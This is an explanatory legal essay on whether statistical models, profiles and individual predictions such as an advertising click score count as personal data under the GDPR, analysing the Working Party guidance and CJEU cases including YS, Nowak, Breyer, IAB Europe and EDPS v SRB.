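# When a statistical model, or its output about one person, is personal data under EU law

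## What is the difference between a model of many people and a prediction about one?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers only personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. It gives people rights over their personal data and puts duties on whoever handles it.

Statistical models fit this scheme awkwardly. A model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction, called its output. Companies build models from the records of thousands or millions of people, and the finished model may be a short list of numbers. They then apply it to one person at a time to choose an advert, set a price or decide on a loan. The GDPR might cover the model, the output, both or neither, depending on the stage of the work.

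### A click model, step by step

For example, a company that sells running shoes might hire an advertising firm to advertise them on news sites. Each time a page loads, the firm wants to know how likely the visitor is to click. For every past showing of the advert, it keeps one line in a log recording whether the visitor had viewed sports pages that week, whether it was evening, and whether the visitor clicked. The log holds ten million ad views but probably covers considerably fewer people, since one person may see the same advert dozens of times.

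The software then trains the model, starting with arbitrary numbers. It uses them to calculate a click probability for each line of the log, compares that with what the visitor did, and shifts the numbers slightly to make the recorded clicks and non-clicks more probable. It repeats this until further shifts bring no gain. The final numbers are the parameters, and this model has three: a baseline of −4, an addition of 1.5 if the visitor viewed sports pages that week, and an addition of 0.5 if it is evening.

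Those three numbers and the formula that combines them are the finished model. It would work the same if the firm deleted the whole log. A neural network also combines numbers by a formula, but it has far more of them. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, describes a simple neural network as layers of nodes joined by weighted connections, and training as the adjustment of those weights.

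Suppose a visitor's browser carries a cookie, a small piece of text that lets the firm recognise the same browser across visits. The text in this cookie is "a91". The firm has no name linked to the cookie, but it has recorded that a91 viewed sports pages this week. The visit is also in the evening, so the sum is −4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = −2.

A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and −2 does not. The logistic function makes the conversion:

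p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is the sum and e is a constant, about 2.718. A large negative sum gives a probability close to 0, a sum of zero gives one half, and a large positive sum gives a probability close to 1. For a visitor who meets neither condition, z is −4 and e⁴ is about 54.6, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 54.6), or 1.8%. For a91, z is −2 and e² is about 7.39, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 7.39), or 11.9%.

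| Visitor | Sum (z) | Click probability |
|---|---|---|
| No sports pages, not evening | −4 | 1.8% |
| No sports pages, evening | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Sports pages, not evening | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Sports pages, evening | −2 | 11.9% |

The model can give only these four answers. Everyone who has viewed sports pages and arrives in the evening gets 11.9%. Those two facts are all that a91 contributes to the calculation, and the rest comes from what earlier visitors did. The figure means that about twelve of every hundred such visitors will click. It does not record anything a91 has done or show whether a91 will be one of the twelve.

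Finally, the firm acts on the output. If a click is worth €1 to the shoe company, showing the advert to a91 is worth about 12 cents, compared with about 2 cents for a baseline visitor, so the firm bids more for the space on a91's screen. The stakes are low for an advert, but a bank may use the same sort of arithmetic to refuse a loan.

### Training subjects and target persons

The example involves two groups of people. The training subjects are those whose ad views went into the log, and the target persons are those to whom the firm applies the finished model. a91 could belong to both groups, if the same browser loaded the advert while the firm was collecting records, but the calculation does not depend on whether it does. Someone who first went online this week and read the sports pages would get the same 11.9%.

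The EDPB observes that developers often design models trained on personal data to make inferences about people other than those in the training data. The reason is commercial. The firm already knows whether the people in its training data clicked on the showings in the log, so it wants predictions for future showings, many of which will go to new people.

The difference is even greater in credit scoring, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes in *The protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing of personal data* (2010). A bank analyses the histories of thousands or millions of good and bad payers to find the characteristics associated with repayment. It then asks an applicant some apparently neutral questions and calculates the chance that this applicant will repay. An applicant who has never had a loan has no repayment history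 for the model to learn from, but the bank still assigns them a creditworthiness category based on how other people behaved. In the Council's words, the bank attributes to the applicant "personal data pertaining to other individuals unknown to them".

Each group also stands to lose something different. A training subject may object that the firm used their records without permission, or fear that the model reveals something about them. A target person usually objects to how they were treated, such as the price, the refusal or the advert. A remedy for the first complaint may do nothing for the second. If the firm deleted one training subject's lines from the log and retrained the model, the three parameters would hardly change, and a91 would still get 11.9%.

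### The definitions in the GDPR

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, "any information" is personal data if it relates to "an identified or identifiable natural person". Lawyers break this definition into four elements: "any information", "relating to", "identified or identifiable", and "natural person".

The EDPB takes "any information" to cover all kinds of information. It also says that personal data may be inaccurate because someone inferred them statistically, so a guess can still be personal data. "Natural person" means a human being as opposed to a company. Most of the argument over models concerns whether information is "relating to" a person and whether that person is "identified or identifiable". Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or result. A person can be identifiable without a name, and Article 4(1) lists an "online identifier" among the means of identification.

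The other relevant definitions in the GDPR depend on the definition of personal data. Processing is any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, use and erasure. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The regulation's examples of these aspects include economic situation, interests and behaviour. The controller is the body that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing. An operation on information that is not personal data is therefore not processing in the GDPR's sense and has no controller.

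Suppose the lines in the log carry cookie labels that make the visitors identifiable. Collecting the log and training on it are then processing of the training subjects' personal data, and the firm that decided to do both is the controller. Looking up a91's reading habits is processing of a91's personal data. Using those habits to calculate a click probability is an automated evaluation of a91's interests, which fits the definition of profiling. Storing the three numbers on the firm's disk is an operation, but it counts as processing only if the numbers are themselves personal data, and they do not appear to describe anyone in particular.

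Early guidance from the regulators does not settle whether a model is personal data when it is not in use. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection until the EDPB replaced it in 2018, told controllers who carry out profiling to meet the GDPR's requirements at three stages: collecting data, analysing them for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. All three stages are activities. The second produces the model and the third uses it, so a controller can follow the instruction without learning whether the model itself is personal data.

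Different companies may also carry out different stages. In one of the Working Party's examples, a data broker compiles profiles of consumers and passes them to another company, which uses them for direct marketing. People can exercise their rights against both companies. If the broker had sold only a formula like the click model, without a list of people, it would be much harder to say whether the buyer had received personal data.

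### A profile and its application

The Working Party took its three stages of profiling from the Council of Europe. *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism* (Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues, 2008) starts from legal scholar Lee Bygrave's definition, which splits profiling into generating a profile and applying it. It then divides the first stage into storing observations and mining them for correlations. In its example, a bank draws up an anonymous list of its bad payers, finds a statistical link between a long stay abroad and missed repayments, and can then use that link to judge a particular customer.

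The 2010 recommendation defines a profile separately from its application. A profile is "a set of data characterising a category of individuals", which someone means to use on a particular person, and profiling is the act of applying it. The Council of Europe's explanatory memorandum adds that the first two stages can use anonymised data, whereas the third generally concerns an identified or identifiable person and creates new personal data about them. Under these definitions, the parameters −4, 1.5 and 0.5 belong to the profile, and a91's 11.9% is a result of applying it.

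The Council of Europe's memorandum calls the three stages a continuous process and argues that, so far as they are inseparable, all of them, including those before the application, count as part of the processing of personal data. Its example is a car insurer that sets premiums by the number of vehicle thefts in the neighbourhood. Even if the theft statistics are fully anonymous, the insurer should still have to use recent and accurate ones, because an error in them will affect somebody's premium.

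That is a good argument for controlling the quality of what goes into a model. It is weaker support for calling the model personal data, since the memorandum says that the recommendation covers anonymous data, "even if only incidentally", to protect the person eventually profiled. The recommendation is also not legally binding. The Working Party says it inspired the GDPR's definition of profiling, but that the two differ because the recommendation excludes processing that involves no inference. A bank that selects customers with incomes above €10,000 a month and assets of at least €1 million is using known facts, so the Council did not consider this profiling. Under the GDPR, it depends on whether the bank is evaluating something about the person.

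By 2020 the notion of a profile had begun to look dated. Yves Poullet, who co-wrote the 2008 report, pointed out in *Why do we need new recommandations on profiling* (2020) that many machine-learning models apply directly to the data and reach a prediction without first creating an explicit profile. The click model is a simple example. It stores no category of "evening sports readers", only two separate additions, and the category appears when a visitor qualifies for both.

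The Council replaced its text the following year with *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* (2021), under which a profile may be data attributed to an individual, data characterising a category, or data intended for application to an individual. A description of evening sports readers and a91's own score can now both be called profiles, so the word no longer distinguishes the group from the person. The new text defines "model" separately, as a mathematical abstraction that gives a simplified description of the data. It also lists the data inferred about a profiled person and information about the model as separate items that the person should be able to obtain from the controller.

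### What turns on the answer

GDPR rights apply to personal data, so the classification determines who can exercise them and over what. If the 11.9% is a91's personal data, the person behind the cookie can in principle ask to see it under Article 15 and, on certain grounds, have it erased under Article 17. They can also stop the use of their data for direct marketing under Article 21(2), and the Working Party stresses that the firm may not ask why.

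It is hard to say who would be entitled to make a request about the three parameters. A training subject might demand their erasure, although ten million ad views produced them together. A target person might demand that the firm stop using a rule it built without any of that person's data. If the parameters are nobody's personal data, neither person can use these articles against the model itself, and the firm can keep applying it to every other visitor after a91 has opted out.

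## How does EU law decide whether information "relates to" a person?

The words "relating to" come from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, and most of the important rulings on them concern that directive. Those rulings still matter because the old and new definitions must have the same meaning, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025).

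Neither law defines "relating to". In everyday speech, information relates to someone when it is about them, as a blood test is about the patient. Cases are harder when the information is about a thing, an event or another person, but somebody uses it in a way that affects the person in question. The parameters of the click model, for example, describe no particular visitor, but the firm uses them to help decide how much to bid to show a91 an advert.

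### Content, purpose or result

The CJEU's current test closely follows one that regulators set out in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007). Under the opinion's test, information relates to a person if it has at least one of three elements: content, purpose or result.

The content element is present when the information is about a particular person, regardless of its purpose or its effect on them. Examples are a patient's test results and a company's folder on a named client. Opinions count as well as facts, so a bank's note that "Titius is a reliable borrower" is information about Titius.

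The purpose element is present when someone uses the information, or is likely to use it, to evaluate a person, treat them in a particular way, or influence their status or behaviour. The result element can be enough on its own, and requires only that using the information is likely to affect a person's rights and interests. The effect need not be major. It is enough that the person may be treated differently from other people.

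The Working Party illustrated how the purpose of using information can make it relate to a person with the example of a house's value. The value is information about an object, and data protection law does not apply if someone uses it solely to show the level of prices in a district. But if the tax authorities use the same figure to work out how much tax the owner owes, it is the owner's personal data.

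A garage's service record works in a similar way. It lists a car's mileage, technical problems and service dates under a plate number, which can be used to identify the owner. When the garage uses the record to bill the owner, the information relates to the owner or the driver. When it uses the record to check a mechanic's productivity, the information also relates to the mechanic.

The Working Party's example for result is a taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer. The data are about cars, and the company's aim is to save fuel and improve the service. But the system would also let the company see whether drivers are speeding, choosing sensible routes or resting outside the car. The Working Party concluded that the data may therefore relate to the drivers too. This is looser than its own definition, which requires a likely impact,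 because nothing in the example suggests that the company intends to use the data to monitor drivers.

Only one of the three elements needs to be present, so the same information can relate to several people for different reasons. The Working Party gave the example of information that relates to Titius because it is about him, to Gaius because someone will use it to decide how to treat him, and to Sempronius because it is likely to affect his rights and interests. It did not say what the information was, but a record of a burglary at Titius's flat would fit. An insurer might use the record to set the premium of Gaius, who lives next door, and the record might lower the price Sempronius can get for the flat downstairs.

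Each item in a document must therefore be assessed separately. In the Working Party's example, Titius, Gaius and Sempronius attend a meeting and Sempronius writes the minutes. Titius's personal data are the fact that he attended and the statements he made. Gaius's statements and Sempronius's summary of the discussion are not Titius's data, even if Titius raised the subject. The Working Party seems to have considered only the content element in this example. If the summary recorded a plan to dismiss Titius, it would presumably be his personal data under the purpose and result elements.

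The Working Party knew that its test was broad, and some scholars now fear that it will make almost everything personal data. The Working Party warned against stretching the law to situations that legislators never meant to cover. But it preferred to keep the definition wide and use the flexibility in the directive's other rules when applying them would be excessively burdensome. This advice from regulators did not bind any court.

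### The narrower English test

The English Court of Appeal had already taken a much narrower view in *Durant v Financial Services Authority* (2003). Michael Durant, who was in a dispute with Barclays Bank, wanted access to data held by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. The regulator had hundreds of documents about his complaint, but the court held that the appearance of his name in a document did not make its contents his personal data (*Data Protection appeal refused leave*, by the barristers' chambers 5RB).

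The judges in *Durant v Financial Services Authority* relied on two notions. The first was whether the information was "biographical in a significant sense", meaning that it went beyond recording someone's involvement in an event with no personal connotations. The second was whether it focused on the person making the request, rather than on somebody else or on a transaction in which that person had an interest. Information about an investigation into a bank's conduct was not about Durant merely because he had asked for the investigation.

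The House of Lords refused permission to appeal. The Working Party disagreed in 2007, writing that data need not "focus" on someone to relate to him. The Court of Appeal later limited *Durant*. According to Counsel's *Edem v Information Commissioner and another*, it held that a tribunal had been wrong to apply *Durant*'s two notions to the names of three officials, because a name is personal data unless it is too common to identify anyone. *Durant* is now mainly of historical interest in EU law, but its underlying idea, that the law protects privacy and should stop where privacy is not at stake, reappeared in the CJEU eleven years later.

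### The asylum files in *YS*

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) arose from three asylum applications in the Netherlands. The authorities refused YS a residence permit. They granted permits to M and S without giving reasons. All three asked to see the "minute" on their case, an internal document in which a case officer explains a draft decision to the colleague who will review it.

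A minute normally contains the applicant's name, date of birth, ethnicity and religion, the history of the case and details of what the applicant said. It then applies the law to these facts. This "legal analysis" can run from a few sentences to several pages, and a detailed one discusses whether the applicant's statements are credible. Until July 2009 the minister gave applicants their minutes on request. The minister then stopped, saying that the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officials had begun to write less down. From then on, applicants received only a summary of the personal data in the minute.

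Even a successful asylum applicant could have good reason to want the analysis. Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Access to Personal Data and the Right to Good Governance*, point out that asylum is in theory temporary, so the state may withdraw it if conditions change in the applicant's home country. The applicant may also have received a weaker form of protection than they were entitled to, and cannot tell without knowing the reasons for the decision.

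Everyone who took a position agreed that the names, dates and other details were personal data, but they disagreed about the legal analysis. The Greek, Austrian and Portuguese governments and the European Commission sided with the applicants, arguing that the analysis was personal data too because it referred to a specific person and drew on that person's characteristics. Greece and the Commission would have excluded purely abstract passages on the meaning of the law. M and S wanted those passages included if they were decisive and the officer had applied them to the applicant. Their claim went furthest, because it would make a general rule relate to each person to whom an official applies it.

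Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who gave the judges a non-binding opinion before they ruled, thought that only information about facts could be personal data. Panopticon's *Legal analysis of individual's situation is not their personal data* (2013) quotes her examples. She considered a person's address personal data, but not an analysis of where that person is legally domiciled. She thought some assessments might qualify, such as "underweight" or "obese", because they express a person's weight, but the reasoning that leads to such a description would not.

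The CJEU also ruled that the analysis was not the applicant's personal data but, at most, information about how the authority had assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation. The Court relied on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check that data about them are correct and have errors corrected. An applicant cannot check a legal analysis in the way they can check a date of birth. Access to the analysis would therefore serve a right to see administrative documents, which the directive did not provide. Personal data in the analysis remain personal data, and the applicant is entitled to a full and intelligible summary of them.

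The Court reached this conclusion without applying the Working Party's test of content, purpose and result. Under that test, the outcome should probably have been different, because the officer wrote the analysis to decide how to treat one person, and its effect on that person was very large.

### Korff's criticism and the replies

Peers (2014), in *Data protection rights and administrative proceedings*, criticised the judgment the same day. He called the reasoning "not very convincing" because nothing in the directive treats administrative documents differently from other collections of personal data. He also thought the Court had answered an unnecessary argument, since the applicants had to show only that the directive gave access to administrative documents containing their personal data, not to all administrative documents.

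Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, went further in *The proposed General Data Protection Regulation* (2014). He argued that the Court had treated data protection as a branch of privacy, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the two as separate rights. He also objected to the comparison with rules on public access to documents, because the directive applied to companies as well as public bodies, and those rules give no access to companies' files. He found it astonishing that the Court had not mentioned Opinion 4/2007, under which the legal analyses were plainly personal data.

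Korff worried most about profiling. A profile also rests on an abstract analysis of facts and assumptions that do not specifically concern the person being profiled. If an asylum seeker could not challenge a legal analysis, states and companies might argue that a customer or suspect could not challenge a profile. He therefore proposed amending the draft GDPR to include the Working Party's three elements and to specify that profiles "by their nature relate to any person to whom they may be applied". The GDPR as adopted contains neither addition.

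Others read the ruling as narrowing the definition of personal data generally. Bloomberg Law's *The European Court of Justice's Key Decision Endorsing a Narrow Definition* (2014) interpreted it as suggesting that personal data meant only the information people need to exercise their rights. Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius shared much of Korff's criticism and called the Court's view of data protection "archaic", but they did not think the ruling had to narrow the definition in other contexts. They argued that the judgment answered particular questions about asylum procedures and that the Court had never expressly rejected the idea that information can relate to someone through its result. They did not want *YS* applied to credit scoring or targeted advertising, where people need to inspect the analyses that determine decisions about them.

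The second of those arguments is correct but not very reassuring, because the Court found that the legal analysis did not relate to the applicants even though it helped to determine whether they could stay in the country. That finding is at least hard to reconcile with a test in which a likely effect is enough. In December 2014 the highest Dutch administrative court, ruling in two of the three cases, excluded the analysis from the right of access altogether. Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that this overlooked any personal data the analysis might contain.

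### The examination script in *Nowak*

Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU used the Working Party's three elements, with "effect" in place of "result". Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an open-book examination. In 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him some documents but withheld his examination script, saying it contained no personal data. Nowak complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner, who agreed with the institute and declined to investigate, under a provision for frivolous or vexatious complaints. He lost in three courts before the Irish Supreme Court referred the matter to the CJEU.

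EU Law Radar, a legal blog, reports that one argument against Nowak in the Irish proceedings relied on Sharpston's distinction in *YS* between facts about a person and legal analysis. Other arguments were that an open-book examination would not be expected to contain personal information, and that Nowak did not need to learn what was in a script he had written himself.

The CJEU sided with Nowak. It held that information relates to a person when "by reason of its content, purpose or effect" it is linked to that person, and found that exam answers are linked to the candidate in all three ways. Their content shows what he knows and sometimes how he thinks, and a handwritten script also shows his handwriting. The purpose of collecting them is to evaluate his professional ability. Their use can affect his chances of entering the profession or getting a job. The court reached this conclusion even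 though he could consult books during the examination.

In passing, the Court contrasted a representative survey, which aims to obtain information that is independent of the individual, with an examination, which aims to establish how one person performed. A survey answer may still be personal data, since it may be about the person who gave it. But the contrast separates two uses of people's records that also occur when a model is built and applied.

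The examiner's comments also met the test. They express an assessment of the candidate's performance, are meant to record it, and can have the same consequences for the candidate as the answers. The Court added that the comments also relate to the examiner, because the same information may be personal data about several people. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had reached the same result, partly because the corrections make little sense without the script, according to Mondaq's *Testing times exam scripts may be personal data*.

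The Commissioner and the Irish government objected that this would give candidates a right to correct their papers. The Court replied that the right of rectification does not let candidates correct wrong answers. A script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers are an accurate record of that. A script would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute had mixed it up with someone else's, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought. The examination questions, however, are not the candidate's personal data.

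### Can *YS* and *Nowak* both be right?

Three of the five judges in *Nowak* had also decided *YS*, and Marko Ilešič was the rapporteur (the judge who prepares the draft judgment) in both cases. The Court was evidently aware of its earlier ruling. Yet an examiner's comments and a case officer's analysis look much alike under the three elements.

| | Examiner's comments | Case officer's legal analysis |
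|---|---|---|
| Content | Assessment of a candidate's knowledge and competence | Assessment of an applicant's case, sometimes including credibility |
| Purpose | To record an evaluation of the candidate | To justify a proposed decision on the applicant |
| Likely effect | Passing or failing | Receiving or losing the chance of a residence permit |
| Personal data of the person assessed? | Yes | No |

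The Court itself gave only a very short explanation, citing *YS* "a contrario" (as a contrasting case). Nowak could use access to check whether his script and the comments were accurate and whether the institute still needed to keep them, whereas an applicant could not check a legal analysis in that way.

The distinction is thin, because an immigration service can mix up two files as easily as an examining body can mix up two scripts, and a minute can misstate what the case officer thought. The Court also reasoned differently in the two cases. In *YS* it partly inferred from the limits of the right of rectification that the analysis was not personal data. In *Nowak* it said that the resulting rights of access and rectification could not affect the classification, although it then showed that those rights would be useful to a candidate.

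Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose confining *YS* to asylum files, which would remove most of the conflict. But as Peers had pointed out, the definition of personal data makes no exception for administrative documents.

A better way to reconcile the cases is to separate a conclusion about a person from the general rule behind it. Sharpston accepted that "obese" might be personal data even though the reasoning that led to it was not. *Nowak* similarly treats the examiner's comments as personal data but not the examination questions. On this reading, a case officer's finding that an applicant's account of an arrest was not credible could be personal data, which *YS* expressly protects even when it appears in a legal analysis. The officer's interpretation of asylum law would not be personal data.

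The Court has not stated this distinction, and it would be hard to apply. An examiner's comments may well include reasons, and the Court did not ask anyone to remove them. Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that officials could separate the personal data in an analysis from the rest of it. Still, this reading is consistent with both judgments and answers part of Korff's worry. After *Nowak*, a company can hardly claim that its assessment of a customer falls outside the definition merely because it is an analysis. It has a stronger argument that the general rule it applied to that customer falls outside the definition.

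### Opinions and their authors in *EDPS v SRB*

The next dispute about "relating to" came from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the bank in June 2017. It asked the consultancy Deloitte to estimate whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB then invited the shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation.

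Participants proved who they were and what they had owned, then answered seven questions on an online form. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. After filtering the comments and removing duplicates, it sent Deloitte the 1,104 that concerned the valuation. Deloitte received the codes, but only the SRB could link them to names.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU bodies, received five complaints that nobody had told the complainants their comments might go to Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken the rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. The SRB challenged this finding in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and won in 2023. The General Court held that the EDPS could not call the comments personal data simply because they were opinions,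 and should have examined their content, purpose and effect to see whether they were linked to a particular person.

In September 2025 the CJEU set that judgment aside. It reasoned that the EDPS must have looked at the content of the comments to find that they expressed opinions. If the content of information links it to a person, there is no need to examine its purpose and effect, because the test is "content, purpose or effect". *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) also highlights this reasoning. The ruling confirms what the Working Party wrote in 2007, at least for content.

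The Court then reasoned more broadly that personal opinions express a person's thinking and so are "necessarily closely linked to that person". Since nobody disputed that the comments were their authors' opinions, the EDPS did not have to examine content, purpose or effect. This does not quite match the first reason, under which the EDPS had examined the content. Burton, in *Rethinking Personal Data*, reads the ruling as a clarification that keeps the general test but makes it unnecessary for opinions. Either way, a shareholder's comment on an accounting method relates to that shareholder even if it reveals nothing else about them. Under *Durant*, the comment would probably not have related to the shareholder, because it contains nothing biographical.

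The shortcut applies only to the author of an opinion, however. The Court took it from the passage in *Nowak* on the examiner, who had written the comments, and acknowledged that it had examined content, purpose and effect for the candidate. No further analysis is therefore needed to show that a reference letter relates to the manager who wrote it, but the ordinary test still determines whether it relates to the employee it describes. The letter will usually meet that test easily, since it is about the employee.

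This has an odd consequence for the Dutch asylum files. The legal analysis in a minute seems to express the case officer's thinking, and the Dutch court had described it as containing the officer's personal considerations. After *EDPS v SRB*, the analysis would therefore relate to the officer, even though under *YS* it still does not relate to the asylum seeker whose case it helped to decide.

The judgment is also of limited help to someone with a score. The 11.9% is not an opinion that a91 expressed, so it can relate to a91 only through its content, purpose or effect. Information that relates to someone is personal data only if that person is also identifiable, a separate requirement on which the Court ruled in the same case.

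In *When data relate to us* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, Korff and Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal draw more from the ruling. They take the judgment to confirm that influencing someone is enough for data to relate to them, even if the data do not describe them. The Court did repeat the general test, which includes effect, but it decided the case on the link between an opinion and its author. In *Nowak*, the information was linked to the person by content and purpose as well as effect. Neither judgment had to decide whether information can relate to someone through its effect alone, when it is not about them and nobody uses it to evaluate them. The wording of the test implies that it can, and the Working Party said so expressly, but in *YS* a serious effect did not persuade the Court.

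## Can someone be identifiable if nobody knows their name?

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information that relates to a person is personal data only if that person is identified or identifiable. If nobody is, the information is anonymous and the regulation does not apply. Suppose someone leaves an unsigned note about their bad knee in a library book. The note is about that person's health, but a reader who finds it ten years later cannot tell who wrote it.

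This requirement matters for a91. The advertising firm uses the 11.9% to decide how to treat this visitor, and that purpose can link the information to a person. But the firm does not know who a91 is and has no commercial reason to find out.

### Recital 26 and singling out

The main guidance on identifiability is in Recital 26, part of the GDPR's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but do not create duties themselves. Under Recital 26, whoever assesses identifiability must consider every method, "such as singling out", that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This excludes methods that work only in theory. The assessment must take into account objective factors such as the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology.

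The 1995 directive had a similar recital but did not mention singling out. The legislators who added the phrase to the GDPR did not define it. It generally means distinguishing one person from everyone else in a group. Read literally, the GDPR's recital makes singling out a means of identifying someone, so identification might be a further step, such as finding out a name. Alternatively, the phrase might be a simple example of how people identify one another.

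The Article 29 Working Party had already taken the broader view in Opinion 4/2007, where it considered a person identified when someone can distinguish them from all other members of a group. It accepted that, in practice, being identified "implies most often a reference to the person's name". *Definition of Identification*, from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, quotes this passage and objects that the passage does not explain why a name identifies anyone. PANELFIT prefers to define identification by what it enables someone to do.

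The Working Party gave examples in which a name is unnecessary or not enough. A common surname will not pick out one person in a country, though it may do so in a classroom. "The man wearing a black suit" may pick out one person among those waiting at a traffic light. In another example, asylum seekers in a shelter conceal their real names, and the staff give each of them a code number linked to a photograph. The staff can then attach information to the right person without learning that person's real name.

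The Working Party applied the same reasoning to the web. A company can categorise the user of a computer and make decisions about them without asking for a name, because it can reach them through the computer. The Working Party also thought that a controller's purpose could determine whether people are identifiable. The operator of a surveillance camera films everyone in order to be able to identify them if necessary, so it cannot claim that they are unidentifiable, even if it says it will identify only a few of them.

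### A visitor's IP address in *Breyer*

Patrick Breyer visited several public websites run by German federal authorities. He wanted the authorities to stop keeping his IP address, the number a computer uses on the internet, after each visit. They logged it with the page, the search terms and the time, to prevent attacks and help prosecute the attackers. The dispute led to the CJEU's judgment in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), decided under the 1995 directive.

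The addresses were dynamic, meaning the internet provider assigns a new one for each connection. Only the provider could tell which customer had used an address at a given moment. A German appeal court had held that the address was personal data for the government only if Breyer revealed his identity during the visit, for instance by entering an email address that contained his name.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU which criterion decides whether a visitor is identifiable, a question on which academics disagreed. Under an "objective" criterion, a visitor is identifiable if anyone, such as the internet provider, can identify them. Under a "relative" criterion, the body that holds the data must be able to identify them without disproportionate effort.

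The CJEU held that one person need not hold all the identifying information, because the directive covers people who are identifiable "indirectly". But whoever holds the data must have a realistic way of combining it with the other information needed. They do not have one if the law prohibits the identification, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

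German law did not allow the provider to give a customer's name directly to the website operator. But after a cyber attack, the operator could apparently contact the competent authority, which could obtain the name from the provider and bring criminal proceedings. The Court left the German judges to verify this. It ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has such legal means of identifying the customer.

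The Court took a broad view of the means by which someone could be identified. It did not ask whether anyone had used the procedure, or had grounds to use it against Breyer. But it seems to have taken a narrower view of identification itself, equating it with finding out who someone is. It stated that a dynamic IP address is not information about an "identified" person because it does not directly reveal the identity of the computer's owner or user.

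However, nobody in the case disputed that statement, and a dynamic address is a poor way to recognise a returning visitor because it keeps changing. The Court contrasted it with a static address, which never changes and allows "continuous identification of the device". A cookie is more like a static address in this respect.

### The consent string in *IAB Europe*

The CJEU considered facts closer to those of a91 in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024). IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, set the rules for a system that passes on people's answers to consent banners. The system encodes the answers in a combination of letters and characters called the TC String, which websites, data brokers and advertising platforms use to see what the user has agreed to.

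The choices in a string do not reveal who made them, and many people may make the same choices. The CJEU held that the string is still personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, link it to an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device and so identify the user. The court reached this conclusion even though IAB Europe could neither see its members' data nor combine the string with other information without outside help. The CJEU later explained in *EDPS v SRB* that IAB Europe had legal means of obtaining the missing information from others.

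Burton takes *IAB Europe* to cover information that enables someone to single out an individual, but the Court may not have gone that far. According to its press release, which PwC's *ECJ* relays, someone who links the string to an IP address may be able to build a profile of the user and work out who they are. If building a profile and identifying the user are separate things, the ruling does not settle whether the profile alone would be enough to make the string personal data.

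### One dataset, two answers in *EDPS v SRB*

*EDPS v SRB* again raised the choice between an objective and a relative criterion. The EDPS argued that the coded comments on Banco Popular were personal data for everyone, including Deloitte, simply because the SRB held the key that linked the codes to names. Recital 26 gave this argument some support, since it treats pseudonymised data as data about an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to attribute the data to that person. Burton describes the EDPS's view as the regulators' long-standing position.

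The CJEU rejected the argument that pseudonymised data are personal data in every case and for every holder. It reasoned that, if they were, there would be no point in examining which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. The SRB had the key, so the comments remained personal data in its hands. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding and the coding also prevented it from identifying the people who wrote the comments by any other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information.

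The Court also relied on *OC v Commission*, a 2024 case about an EU body's press release that described a person without naming her. The body knew who she was, but the judges also examined whether the release's readers could reasonably identify her, for example by searching the internet.

The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* is less useful to companies than it may first appear, partly because of how it treats data that are passed on. In a 2023 case about vehicle data, the CJEU had held that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to someone who can identify the person. They are then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the controller too. *EDPS v SRB* applied this to pseudonymised data. If it cannot be ruled out that a later recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient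 does with them.

The other limit concerns the duty to inform people about who will receive their data. The Court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view at the time of collection, so the SRB should have told the shareholders about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

Chiara reads the judgment as upholding a relative approach, which is hard to dispute. EDRi says it confirms that pseudonymised data are still personal data, which is true for the holder of the key but contradicts the Court's conclusion about other holders. Burton welcomes the flexibility but expects awkward contract negotiations in which one party insists that a dataset is personal data and the other considers it anonymous in its own hands.

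No court decided whether the data was personal data for Deloitte. The CJEU sent the remaining issues back to the General Court, and both parties then withdrew the case, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*.

### Is singling someone out enough?

The EU courts did not have to decide in any of these cases whether a company identifies people merely by telling them apart. *Breyer* concerned a legal means of obtaining a customer's name, and *IAB Europe* involved an IP address. In *EDPS v SRB*, each code was assigned to a comment rather than a person. The SRB had also removed duplicates, so Deloitte could not tell whether one shareholder or several had made the same comment.

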